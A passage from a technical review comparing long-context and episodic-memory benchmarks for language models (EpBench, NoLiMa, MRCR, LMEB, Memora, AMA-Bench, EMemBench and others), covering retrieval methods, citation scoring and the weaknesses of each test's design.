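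OpenAI's version scores how similar the model's answer is to the correct text, so a wrong poem about tapirs can still earn some credit for words it shares with the right one. The results are therefore not the share of questions on which a model picked the right poem. Reports of any score also need to give the number of identical requests, because a model that chose among them at random would be right half the time with two and an eighth of the time with eight.

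In MRCR, as in EpBench's questions with common cues, many passages fit the same words. But an EpBench question about Ramos requires all five of his dates, while an MRCR question requires only one poem. A model could do well on MRCR by locating a single position in the order and still leave out events when asked for a full list.

MRCR and EpBench also define order differently. MRCR's second poem is the second one in the text, so a model could find it with a sense of text position like the one Pink and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. EpBench's latest event is the one with the latest date.

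### Asking for the evidence

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model found the right passage, so Banerjee and colleagues numbered the lines of NoLiMa-style texts and asked models to cite every line that supported their answer. They scored the answer, the citations, and whether both were correct.

In one example, the needle is a sentence about Stuart having been vegan for years, and the question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" Answering it requires knowing that brandade is made with fish. In the two-needle version, a second sentence in the text gives that fact, and the model should cite both lines.

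On these two-needle questions, models answered correctly 76.2% of the time on average, but did so with both citations only 49.9% of the time. So about a third of the correct answers, (76.2 − 49.9)/76.2, lacked full evidence.

| Model | Cited the sentence about the character | Cited the sentence about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
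| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

A missing citation doesn't always mean the model failed to find the sentence. GPT-4o probably knew that brandade contains fish, so it could answer without the second sentence, even though that sentence repeats the unusual word from the question. o3-mini's results look more like word matching, because it usually cited the sentence that mentions the food but often missed the one about the character, which shares no key words with the question.

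Banerjee and colleagues also made the second sentence false, to reduce the role of outside knowledge and make the model rely on the text. One such sentence says that falafel contains minced lamb, so a vegan couldn't eat it. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and accuracy with both citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. More than a third of the correct answers still lacked full evidence. The model may have guessed some of these, since a character with a dietary restriction is an obvious candidate for any question about who can't eat a certain food.

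Asking for citations can also change the answers. At 200,000 characters, GPT-4o answered 14 of 16 two-hop questions correctly without citations and seven with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from eight to ten when asked for citations. Researchers should therefore run each question with and without citations.

The paper's title says that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reading, but "retrieval" here means the search program in a RAG system. On a set of questions about news articles, the ten best search results contained at least one of the required facts 82% of the time and all of them only 19%. A model can't use facts that the search program didn't give it. These results don't show that models are good at finding facts in a long text that is already in their context.

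When Banerjee and colleagues put all the necessary articles in the context, along with 20 others, GPT-5 answered 86% of 50 news questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited all the required lines for only 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82% and 8%. These questions need two to four facts from different articles, so they resemble EpBench's scattered events more than single-needle questions do. But news articles repeat one another, so a model may have cited a good line that wasn't in the answer key.

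EpBench would suit this method better, because it records which chapters match each question. A model could give a chapter number with each date it lists. For example, one model wrongly gave September 3 as the date of Ramos's latest event. A chapter number would have shown whether the model had misread the right chapter or used a chapter about someone else.

### How these tasks compare with EpBench

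The tests put the difficulty in different places, so a high score on one doesn't imply a high score on another.

| Test | What a word search would find | Passages needed for the answer | Main source of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpBench | Every matching chapter, if the question uses only dates, places and names | 1 to 17 chapters | Events that match part of the cue |
| NoLiMa | Almost nothing useful | 1 sentence | The amount of other text |
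| VAL Probing | The exact place in the text | 1 item | Many items of the same kind |
| OpenAI's MRCR | All the identical requests | 1 piece of writing, plus the order of the requests | The other identical requests |
| Banerjee and colleagues' two-needle questions | The sentence about the food | 2 sentences | Outside knowledge |

Content is the closest of EpBench's four cues to those in NoLiMa, because a chapter doesn't have to name the type of event it describes. But each NoLiMa question has only one answer, so the test doesn't measure how well a model can find five or ten events it must recognise by association.

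GPT-4o's results suggest that such questions would be very hard for a model of its generation. Matching words made a single fact much easier for it to find, and without them it missed about 30% of single needles at 32,000 tokens. In the run by Rajesh and colleagues, it found only 23% of the correct items on EpBench when six or more events matched the question, even though most of those questions repeated the book's exact words.

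## Does searching the text first work better than reading all of it?

With the whole 200-chapter book in its context, GPT-4o missed most of the events that matched a common cue. A search program could help by giving the model only the relevant parts of the book, but the model can't use anything the search leaves out. On EpBench, GPT-4o did better when a search gave it complete chapters than when it had the whole book. When the search returned single paragraphs, GPT-4o did much worse on questions about one event.

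### How similarity search picks its pieces

Huet and colleagues first split the long book into paragraphs. The chapter lengths they report add up to 1,084 paragraphs, with an average of about 95 tokens each. An embedding model turned the question and each paragraph into a list of numbers, or vector. The program then compared the question's vector q with each paragraph's vector d by cosine similarity,

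cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The paragraphs with the highest scores went into the prompt, each labelled with its chapter and paragraph number.

Suppose the question is when Ezra Edwards was at Bethpage Black Course. Paragraph 2 of his chapter contains both his name and the place, so it should score well. The date is in paragraph 7, which refers to Edwards only as "he". The program scores each paragraph separately, so a high score for paragraph 2 doesn't raise the score of paragraph 7. Paragraphs about Edwards's other events, or about other people at the golf course, may well score higher than paragraph 7, and then the model never receives the date.

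The cue and the answer appear in the same paragraph in only about 29% of chapters. Paragraph search does better than this suggests because it returns several paragraphs, some of which may come from the same chapter.

How well paragraph search works depends on the cue in the question. When one event matched, the four models that used paragraph search scored about 0.9 if the question gave the type of event, 0.5 to 0.7 if it gave a character, 0.4 to 0.7 if it gave a place, and 0.3 to 0.4 if it gave a date. GPT-4o answered all of those date questions correctly when it had the whole book.

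A date is probably a weak cue for embedding search because it makes up only a few tokens of a paragraph. Embeddings may also place two September dates close together because the dates have similar meanings. A text search for the exact date would have found the paragraph containing it every time, although the answer could still have been in another paragraph.

### Paragraphs or whole chapters?

As a comparison, Huet and colleagues also searched for whole chapters. The table gives GPT-4o's lenient F1 on the long book.

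| What GPT-4o received | No event | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | 6+ events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Selected paragraphs | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Selected chapters | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

When the search returns whole chapters, any cue that finds the right chapter also retrieves the answer. GPT-4o's score on single events rose from 0.60 to 0.82, about the same as with the whole book. Its scores on two events and on three to five events were higher than with the whole book, by 2.4 and 3.4 standard errors. On six or more events, the gain of 0.07 was only 1.6 standard errors.

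However, chapter search relied on knowledge of the test. Each chapter covers exactly one event, so the program cut the text at the true boundaries between events. It also returned 17 chapters because no question about this book needs more. A program searching a diary or a case file would not have either advantage. Huet and colleagues describe chapter search as an ideal upper bound.

The weaker models gained more from paragraph search than GPT-4o did. Claude 3 Haiku's score on single events rose from 0.39 with the whole book to 0.57. With paragraph search, all four models scored between 0.57 and 0.60 on single events, although they had ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 with the whole book. The search step probably limits these scores, since the choice of model made so little difference. On absent events the models still differed widely, from 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because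 the search step doesn't determine when a model refuses to answer.

On the short book, GPT-4o did worse with chapter search than when it read all 10,000 tokens. Its score fell from 0.96 to 0.88 on single events and from 0.93 to 0.62 on pairs. The search probably returned fewer than 17 of the book's 19 chapters, because the 0.62 would be hard to explain if it had returned that many.

### Storing the book in the model's weights

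Fine-tuning avoids both the long prompt and the search. Huet and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the 3,199 questions about single events in the long book, then tested it without the text. They reasoned that these facts are enough to answer all the other questions. A model that has learned about Jackson Ramos's carnival in Central Park and his flash mob at Ellis Island could, in principle, list both places when asked where he has been.

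| Matching events | None | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The training set included these questions, so the score of 0.83 measures memorisation, which was still incomplete after 30 passes. On the short book, with 468 training questions, the same procedure gave a score of 1.00.

The training data also included about 16 questions per event (3,199/196), with different cues and different details to retrieve, and training covered each event roughly 490 times. The model still did not learn to list a character's events. It seems to have stored many separate links between questions and answers, rather than a record of events that it could search in new ways.

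This is good evidence against one simple way of training, but weaker evidence against storing events in weights in general. Every training question matched exactly one event, so the model had no examples of combining several events or of refusing. A fairer experiment would include training examples of both kinds for half of the characters and test the model on the other half. If it still gave one place per person, the problem would lie in how the weights store the events rather than in a habit of answering from a single event.

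### A record of who was where and when

The Generative Semantic Workspace (GSW), which Rajesh and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses GPT-4o to turn the book's chapters into a structured record before anyone asks a question. It then answers from that record instead of the original text.

Their main example asks for every place where Carter Stewart took part in a scientific conference. One of the two was at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, in a chapter that gives the place, the date and Stewart's name in three different paragraphs and mostly refers to its protagonist as "he". The system handles it in these steps:

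1. It works out who the pronouns in the chapter refer to, then cuts the chapter into pieces of three sentences.
2. For each piece, GPT-4o lists the people, places, dates and objects, with their roles, states and actions. A further prompt links those that share a place or a date.
3. The system merges the pieces of a chapter. When it learns the date of one item, it passes the date on to everything linked with that item, so Stewart acquires September 22, 2026 even though no sentence places him on that day.
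4. GPT-4o writes a short summary for each person or thing. Stewart's says that he was a presenter at a scientific conference at the museum on that date.

To answer the question, the system picks out the names "Carter Stewart" and "Scientific Conference" and looks for the same strings in the record. The matches include a mime performance and a literary festival that Stewart attended at Yankee Stadium. An embedding model then ranks the summaries by similarity to the question. The two conferences rank first, and GPT-4o correctly names the museum and Bethpage Black Course.

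GSW used 1,568 tokens of context for this question. HippoRAG2, which chooses chapters with a graph of phrases and supplies their full text, used 8,225, and GPT-4o's answer included three wrong places. With GraphRAG, which supplies summaries drawn from a graph of the text, the context was 8,220 tokens, and the answer missed one place and included two wrong ones. Rajesh and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their system's strengths, so the full results are a better guide to how the systems compare.

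### Results on 200 and 2,000 chapters

All the methods in the next table used GPT-4o to write the answers. Chapter search in this table is a plain similarity search with a different embedding model, Voyage-03, and LightRAG is a third graph-based system. The scoring is stricter than EpBench's lenient F1, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Huet and colleagues.

| Method | F1, 200 chapters | F1, 2,000 chapters | Tokens per question, 200 chapters |
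|---|---|---|---|
| GSW | 0.850 | 0.773 | 3,587 |
| Chapter search | 0.771 | 0.675 | 8,771 |
| HippoRAG2 | 0.753 | 0.635 | 8,771 |
| GraphRAG | 0.714 | 0.544 | 7,340 |
| LightRAG | 0.678 | 0.494 | 40,476 |
| Whole book | 0.629 | – | 101,120 |

GSW scored 0.221 higher than GPT-4o did with the whole book. Plain chapter search scored 0.142 higher, almost two thirds of that gain, and also beat all three graph-based systems on both books. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the model about 9% of the text in complete chapters, and the structured record adds a smaller gain.

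The next table shows where that gain comes from. Each cell gives precision, then recall. For absent events the two are equal.

| Method, 200 chapters | No event | 1 event | 2 events | 3–5 events | 6+ events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSW | 0.98 | 0.76, 0.86 | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.82 |
| Chapter search | 0.91 | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.62 |
| HippoRAG2 | 0.83 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.94, 0.68 |
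| Whole book | 0.84 | 0.73, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.53 | 0.70, 0.42 | 0.81, 0.23 |

GSW and chapter search have the same recall for a single event, and GSW does better only when there is more than one event to find. If a cue fits nine events, these figures mean that GPT-4o finds about two of them when it reads the whole book, between five and six with chapter search, and a little over seven with GSW. Rajesh and colleagues put the improvement over HippoRAG2 in the last column at about 20%, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 15 percentage points.

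The record did not help GPT-4o on the short book, where it scored 0.842 with the whole text and 0.834 with GSW. Together with the earlier result for chapter search, this suggests that a model gains little from searching a text it can already read well.

The token counts also leave out the cost of building the record, which Rajesh and colleagues estimate at about $15 for 200 chapters. At their prices, each question then costs $0.009 with GSW, $0.022 with chapter search and $0.253 with the whole book. The record would recover its cost after 62 questions compared with reading the whole book, but only after more than 1,100 compared with chapter search, which is more than the 686 questions in EpBench.

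The larger book has 1,967 chapters and about 1,012,000 tokens, far more than GPT-4o's context window can hold, so the comparison covers only methods that search. GSW had higher recall than chapter search in every group, with 0.84 versus 0.76 for one event, 0.86 versus 0.80 for two, 0.79 versus 0.64 for three to five, and 0.63 versus 0.48 for six or more.

Part of the drop in the last group comes from the limit of 17 chapters per question, which Rajesh and colleagues kept to control costs even though some cues in this book match up to 138 chapters. If each of those 138 chapters added a different item to the answer, even a perfect search could supply only 12% of the list. Results for questions with at most 17 matching chapters would separate the effect of the limit from any failure to find events.

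On this book, GraphRAG scored higher than GSW on absent events, 0.94 to 0.87. But GraphRAG's recall on single events was only 0.49, so some of its correct refusals may simply come from failing to find things.

### Testing the search alone

In all these experiments, the final score depends on both the search program and the model that reads its results. *LMEB* measures the search alone, by scoring how an embedding model ranks the event texts for each question. The score, nDCG@10, depends on the ten highest-ranked texts. If rᵢ is 1 when the text at rank i is relevant and 0 when it isn't, then

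DCG = Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

and nDCG divides this by the highest value that any ranking could reach. With one matching event, a search that puts it first scores 100 on *LMEB*'s scale, and one that puts it second scores 63.

The main comparison covers 30 embedding models and averages each model's episodic memory scores over EpBench and KnowMeBench, which is made from autobiographical writing. The best model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 70.89. BM25, which only matches words, scored 66.11, beating 21 of the 30 models and tying with one. On the other kinds of material in the comparison, such as conversations and scientific papers, BM25 was between 12 and 16 points behind the best embedding model.

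Keyword search is therefore unusually competitive on these event questions. We would expect this on EpBench, because its questions repeat names, places and dates exactly, but we can't tell from an average over two datasets how much each contributes to the effect.

Rerankers raised one embedding model's episodic score from 61.75 to as much as 79.35 by reordering its first 100 results. A reranker reads the question and a candidate text together, whereas an embedding model turns each into a vector separately. Reading the two together may make it easier to check that a text contains the right person and date.

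Scores on ordinary passage search, by contrast, barely predicted which embedding model would do well on the episodic tasks, with a correlation of 0.06 across the 30 models. A developer who chooses an embedding model by its general search ranking may therefore get one that does poorly on these tasks.

*LMEB* groups EpBench's questions by the detail they ask for, such as a time or place, rather than by the cue they give. Grouping by cue would be more informative for a search test, because the program has to use the cue to find the event. *LMEB*'s grouping therefore can't show whether newer embedding models still have the trouble with dates seen in the paragraph-search results.

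The score is also a poor measure of complete recall. If 17 events match and the first ten results are all relevant, nDCG@10 is 100 although seven events are missing. Such a test also can't include questions about events that are absent from the text, since no passage is relevant to them.

### General recall or a copy of the answer key?

EpBench records each event's date, place, character and type. A system that extracts these details from the book has largely reconstructed the answer key, and could then answer most questions by filtering them, as the benchmark's own program does.

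GSW comes close to this, and several of its settings suit the test. It makes one record per chapter, so it has the true boundaries between events. It finds names by matching strings, which works because the questions repeat them exactly. Its prompt for GPT-4o also describes the answer as "a SINGLE entity representing a person, event, location or time period". The word "single" fits badly with questions that need lists as answers, but the instruction discourages the long descriptions that lower precision.

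Other systems tested on EpBench share parts of this design. Tan and colleagues' system matches cues to events under the same four headings. Ma and colleagues built CAST for conversations. It groups neighbouring messages into a scene if they are close in at least two of time, place and topic, and then builds a profile of each person from the scenes they appear in.

Ma and colleagues report that CAST beat the other systems by an average of 8.11% in F1 across EpBench and a set of long conversations. But its scene index only reorders the five passages that an ordinary search has already selected, moving those it also found to the front. It can't add a passage that the first search missed. The three short books used in the tests would seldom reveal this limitation, because no cue in the original short book fits more than three events.

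There is also evidence that GSW does more than copy the format. To connect Stewart with a museum named in another paragraph, it has to interpret the chapter, and that is a useful ability on any text about people and events. When Rajesh and colleagues removed the links between people, places and dates, F1 fell from 0.850 to 0.811, still above plain chapter search. Recall for six or more events fell from 0.82 to 0.72. (The ablation table is labelled as covering 548 questions, while the full system's figures match those for all 686, so the size of the drop is approximate.)

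Annotators also compared GSW's records of news reports with the output of three older methods for extracting events, and preferred GSW's records in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the subject and the older method. This shows that the extraction step works on real text, but the comparison doesn't test recall because nobody asked questions about the reports.

A record made in advance contains only what the extraction step kept, while a model with the full text can still look for details that nobody expected to matter. EpBench barely measures this disadvantage. Questions about minor incidents, such as who nearly fell at Edwards's parkour workshop, would show how much of a chapter is in the record.

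Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that current tests barely cover how people's roles and circumstances change over a long story, and they are developing a new benchmark for this. As a simpler check, researchers could remove the chapter breaks from the existing book, replace names and dates in the questions with descriptions, and ask about incidents outside the four headings. A system that had learned to recall events should then lose some accuracy, but one that depended on the format would lose most of its advantage over plain search.

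## Do the results carry over to autobiographies, conversations and agents' records?

In EpBench's book, every event has one full date, no fact changes, no event causes another, and the model under test plays no part in the story. Five newer or parallel tests use novels, chats and logs without some of these simplifications. Models still leave items out when the answer is scattered through the text, and they still accept false premises, but the evidence is mixed on whether time is a special weakness.

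### Vague dates and flashbacks

*KnowMe-Bench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,580 questions about three long autobiographical works: Knausgård's *My Struggle*, the *Neapolitan Novels* and Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Each is 1.15 to 1.76 million tokens long, more than ten times the length of the 200-chapter EpBench book.

Language models first cut the novels into small units and recorded the time, place, events and narrator's thoughts for each one. They then moved flashbacks to when the remembered events happened. For example, if the narrator stands on a staircase in May 1954 and remembers an episode from May 1953, only the episode moves to 1953. The questions here ask which event came first in the narrator's life, whereas Pink and colleagues asked which passage came first in a book.

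Three of the seven tasks cover facts, false premises, and durations or order. In the other four, a model must rank events by a quality such as danger, find what triggered a memory, relate behaviour to inner feelings, and explain motives. The answer key comes from the extracted units, except for the questions about motives, which literary experts wrote. A GPT-4o judge scores each answer from 0 to 5.

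This answer key is less certain than EpBench's because a model supplies exact timestamps where a novel is vague about time. For example, the key gives five minutes as the time between a girl hitting the narrator with a paper wad and a teacher falling to the floor, but that may be the model's estimate. The models under test probably also read the rebuilt text, in which the pipeline has already resolved the vague dates. If so, the test measures how well they handle flashbacks more than how well they interpret expressions such as "last week".

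The table shows scores out of 100 for facts and for time. Mem0 is a memory system that stores and updates facts about people and things, while MemOS keeps a chronological log.

| Model | Facts, alone | Facts, Mem0 | Facts, MemOS | Time, alone | Time, Mem0 | Time, MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 59.9 | 70.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.4 | 73.2 | 69.6 | 54.1 | 51.6 | 60.8 |
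| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5 | 60.8 | 56.3 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 53.4 |

Mem0 improved every model's recall of facts but lowered every model's score on time. Wu and colleagues suggest that it treats past facts as current, so that "I liked apples as a child" becomes a current preference. The log avoids this because it keeps the order of events. Flashbacks seem to make questions about time harder. Qwen3-32B on its own scored 38.5 on these questions for *My Struggle*, which has the most flashbacks, compared with 44.4 and 50.4 for the other two works.

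Three of the four models did worse on questions about time than on questions about facts when they worked alone. But the novels didn't fit in their context windows, so the models saw only the beginning and the end, and some of the errors must come from the missing text.

Famous novels also have the leakage problem that EpBench avoids. Without any text, a model correctly answered 89.1% of the questions on ranking and memory triggers when the original names were kept, and 33.2% after the researchers replaced them. With text in the prompt, the four models scored between 36 and 47 on these tasks, so much of that score may not come from recalling the text. For example, common sense helps a lot with a question where the model must rank three acts by boldness, from throwing dolls into a basement to accusing a feared neighbour to his face.

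*LongMemEval* (2024) uses invented chats between a user and an assistant. It tests whether a model can recall facts from one session, reason across several sessions, reason about time, keep track of updated facts, and recognize when to give no answer. *ENGRAM* (2025) describes the usual version as 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens, and notes that many of the questions depend on the order of updates. *DeferMem* (2026) uses a larger version, with about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens per history. The correct answers are facts stated in the chats.

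*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems on this test range from 68% to 85%, depending on the system, the model and the version. These scores combine all the question types, so they don't show whether questions about time are harder than the others.

Relative dates remain the least tested of these gaps. EpBench could test them with little extra work by stating some dates relative to another chapter, such as "three days after the fashion show in Port Jefferson". The answer key would stay exact because the generator already has both dates, and a model would have to find both chapters to work out the date.

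### Facts that change

Events in EpBench stay true, whereas a person's budget or favourite author can change several times in a few months. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a test built around such changes. A simulator gives each of ten invented users a history of preferences, activities and goals, and records what is true after every session. As in EpBench, the text is written after the facts are set, here by language models that write the conversations. Three other models check each conversation against the record, and people check a 5% sample.

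The 600 questions ask a model to remember details (for example, by producing a complete project summary), to reason over them (how much of the budget is left) or to recommend something that suits the user's current taste. Repeating an outdated fact costs marks. If P is the share of required facts that an answer includes and A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, the score is

max[0, P − λ(1 − A)]

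where λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts of both kinds. Suppose an answer should include four facts and leave out two. If it includes three and repeats one outdated fact, it scores 3/4 − (1/3)(1/2) ≈ 0.58. An invented fact that was never true costs nothing under this formula, a leniency that it shares with EpBench's main score.

Uddin and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025. The table compares GPT-5.2, which read as much of the history as would fit in its context window, with LangMem, a memory system that used the much weaker GPT-4o-mini to write its answers. Scores are out of 100.

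| History | Average sessions | Sessions needed per question | Remembering, GPT-5.2 | Remembering, LangMem | Reasoning, GPT-5.2 | Reasoning, LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 155 | 5.3 | 25.3 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 30.0 |
| Month | 615 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Quarter | 1,991 | 28.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 17 and 28 on remembering, about as badly as GPT-5.2. Uddin and colleagues report that the longer histories exceeded the context window and the models never received some of the relevant text, so these scores don't show that such models recall badly. LangMem's results are better evidence. Its remembering score fell by 29 points from the week to the month but by only three from the month to the quarter, although the history more than tripled in length.

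Outdated facts lowered scores more as the histories grew. Memory systems lost an average of 18.2 points over a week and 29.5 over a quarter, out of a possible 300 across the three tasks. In one case, the system recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. A system that stores everything and never marks a fact as superseded will retrieve the old preference as easily as the new one.

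### Causes and consequences

In an agent's log, later events depend on earlier ones. A program can't read a file it has deleted, and a player can't open a gate without the key. For *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 208 logs of agents browsing websites, fixing software, querying databases, playing games and doing other tasks. The logs average 57,506 tokens, and the longest has almost a million. Trained annotators wrote 12 questions about each log, and a second annotator checked them.

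The questions fall into four types. Recall covers what happened and in which order. Causal inference covers what an action required or why it failed. State updating covers how something changed, such as the number of users in a list of search results. State abstraction requires a summary, for instance of how the agent kept repeating itself. The table shows the percentage of answers that a model judge accepted.

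| Model | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 80 | 66 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70 | 72 | 66 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 51 | 50 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 52 | 49 | 37 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest average score, 72%. It did no worse on causal questions than on recall, but its score on changes of state was 12 points below its recall score, a gap of about five standard errors if we treat the questions as independent. The two weakest models scored lower on causal questions than on recall. All four models scored lowest on summaries, which draw on many parts of the log.

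Some causal questions may need little memory. The researchers also generated 1,200 questions from simulated environments, and one of their examples states that the agent is carrying nothing and asks whether it can drop something. The answer is no, which follows from the question without the log. Testing models without the logs would show how common such questions are.

Zhao and colleagues also built a memory system that records causal links. It scored 57% with Qwen3-32B, and 43% when they replaced the record of links with a plain similarity index. Scores for recall and causal inference fell by about the same amount, and the score for state updating fell the most proportionally. The record evidently preserved useful detail, but the results don't show that the causal links themselves raised the score.

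On EpBench, searching with HippoRAG2 beat reading the whole book, but on these logs it scored 45%, against 52% when Qwen3-32B read the log directly. One likely reason is that the logs are often short. In four of the six kinds of task, the average log is under 27,000 tokens, which fits in Qwen's window. Searching didn't help GPT-4o on EpBench's short book either.

*REMem* (2026) distinguishes recollecting an event with its time and place from reasoning over several events, such as to understand a cause. Its memory system links dated summaries of events to individual facts and can search them repeatedly before it answers. Across four benchmarks, it beat earlier systems, including Mem0 and HippoRAG 2, by 3.4 percentage points on recollection and 13.4 on reasoning. Similarly, Rajesh and colleagues found on EpBench that a structured record improved recall only when more than one event matched.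 The older systems may have had less room to improve on recollection, so the larger gain on reasoning doesn't prove that reasoning is harder.

### Events the model took part in

The agents in those logs were usually not the models that answered the questions. *EMemBench* has each model play a game and then asks about that game, which is closer to Tulving's idea of memory for one's own past. It uses 15 text adventures and a visual survival game, with up to 200 steps and roughly 80 questions per run. A program computes the answers from the game's internal state and scores the replies by fixed rules, so the test needs no judge.

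The table gives GPT-5.1's accuracy on the text games, first with the log of its game in the prompt and then with Mem0. The examples are adapted from the question templates.

| Type | Example | Log in prompt | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | What did you do at step 40? | 76.7% | 43.4% |
| Multi-hop | What did you do three steps after first getting the lamp? | 35.7% | 8.7% |
| Induction | How many different places did you visit? | 30.7% | 23.0% |
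| Spatial | Which of these two places was closer? | 34.5% | 13.5% |
| Temporal | Had you seen the cave before you entered the garden? | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| Logical | Where did you pick up the most items? | 57.6% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial | When did you first get the sword? (never) | 46.9% | 92.1% |

Across all types, GPT-5.1 scored 49.7% with the log. The best result on the text games was 51.9%, from Qwen3-32B with A-MEM, a system that links notes to one another. People who could consult their own logs averaged 65.6%, and 71.6% on a subset of the games when they had three minutes per question instead of one.

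To test whether it matters that the model played the game itself, *EMemBench* had GPT-4.1 play each text game once and every method answer questions about that fixed log. When GPT-5.1 simply read the text, it did better on the fixed log than on its own games, while memory systems, especially LangMem and A-MEM, gained more from their own games. The paper's explanation is that memory systems work as intended when they can store events during play. But the two conditions also involve different games and therefore different questions. A cleaner experiment would have two models play and then have each answer questions about both logs.

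How a model plays also affects how hard its test is. Mem0's accuracy averaged 44% on runs that ended early and 29% on runs that reached the 200-step limit. *EMemBench* therefore offers a version with questions about only the first 50 steps.

An agent's record matters in practice because the agent has to act on it. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same agent six different memory systems, the systems that answered more questions correctly also completed more tasks. The correlation was 0.96 in a text game and 0.98 on database queries, though six systems is a small sample.

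### Which of EpBench's patterns recur?

None of the five tests covers EpBench's four details evenly.

| Test and material | Time | Place | Entity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpBench, generated book | Dates, latest event, order | Named places | Main characters | Types of event |
| Wu and colleagues, novels | Durations, order | Mainly in the cue | People and objects | Events, feelings, motives |
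| *LongMemEval*, chats | Temporal reasoning | No category | One user | Facts, preferences, updates |
| Uddin and colleagues, chats | Current or outdated facts | No category | One user | Preferences, activities, goals |
| Zhao and colleagues, agents' logs | Steps, sequences | No category | One agent | Actions, states, causes |
| *EMemBench*, own games | Steps, order, delays | Locations, routes, distances | One player | Actions, items, observations |

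Recall by entity is the most neglected. Except in the novels, each history follows a single user, agent or player, so a model never has to work out which of 34 people was at the library on a given day. It therefore has little chance to confuse one person's events with another's, which caused many of GPT-4o's mistakes on EpBench. Only *EMemBench* reports a separate score for place.

**More matching events.** Systems also give incomplete answers on these benchmarks when an answer has many parts. Retrieving only some of the items caused 18 of 25 sampled errors on Memora's remembering questions and all 25 sampled reasoning errors. In an *EMemBench* game with 25 locations, a model counted 18. Memora's scores decline as histories lengthen from a week to a quarter, but the longer histories also bring more sessions per question and more outdated facts, so the decline can't isolate the effect of extra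 matches as EpBench's groups can. *LongMemEval* is even less suited to isolating that effect, because its questions need 1.9 sessions on average and never more than six, by Uddin and colleagues' count.

**Time.** The results on novels give some support to the idea that questions about time are harder, but in the text games, scores were higher on temporal questions (54.1%) than on spatial ones (34.5%). Guessing explains part of that gap. Three of the five temporal templates have yes-or-no answers, and two of the six spatial templates offer two options. If each template supplies equally many questions, guessing on those alone earns about 30% on temporal questions and 17% on spatial ones. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 34% for time, (54.1 − 30)/70, and 21% for place, so a gap remains.

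Questions labelled "temporal" also test different skills, such as working out a timeline from a few statements in a chat, ordering individual steps in a game, or copying a date from a chapter. *EMemBench* compared its results for Qwen3-32B with published ones for LoCoMo, another test based on long conversations. Memory systems raised scores on LoCoMo's temporal questions by 17 to 35 points but lowered scores on temporal questions about the games by 7 to 14.

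Difficulty with invented events is the pattern that recurs most clearly. Wu and colleagues ask about events that never happened but combine real people, places and times, much as EpBench's inner questions do. Working alone, the four models scored between 42 and 72 out of 100 on these questions. With its own log in the prompt, GPT-5.1 correctly rejected fewer than half of the false premises in the text games. Mem0 raised this to 92% but cut accuracy on simple facts from 77% to 43%, so some of the correct rejections probably came from failing to find anything.

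Scores from different tests can't be ranked against each other, because a score of 60 may be the average of a judge's marks, the share of answers accepted, or the share of required facts given, minus a deduction for outdated ones. Also, some models read the whole record, while others saw only its beginning and end. Comparing conditions within one test is safer, and would be more useful if researchers ran the same models on several of these tests with the complete text in context.
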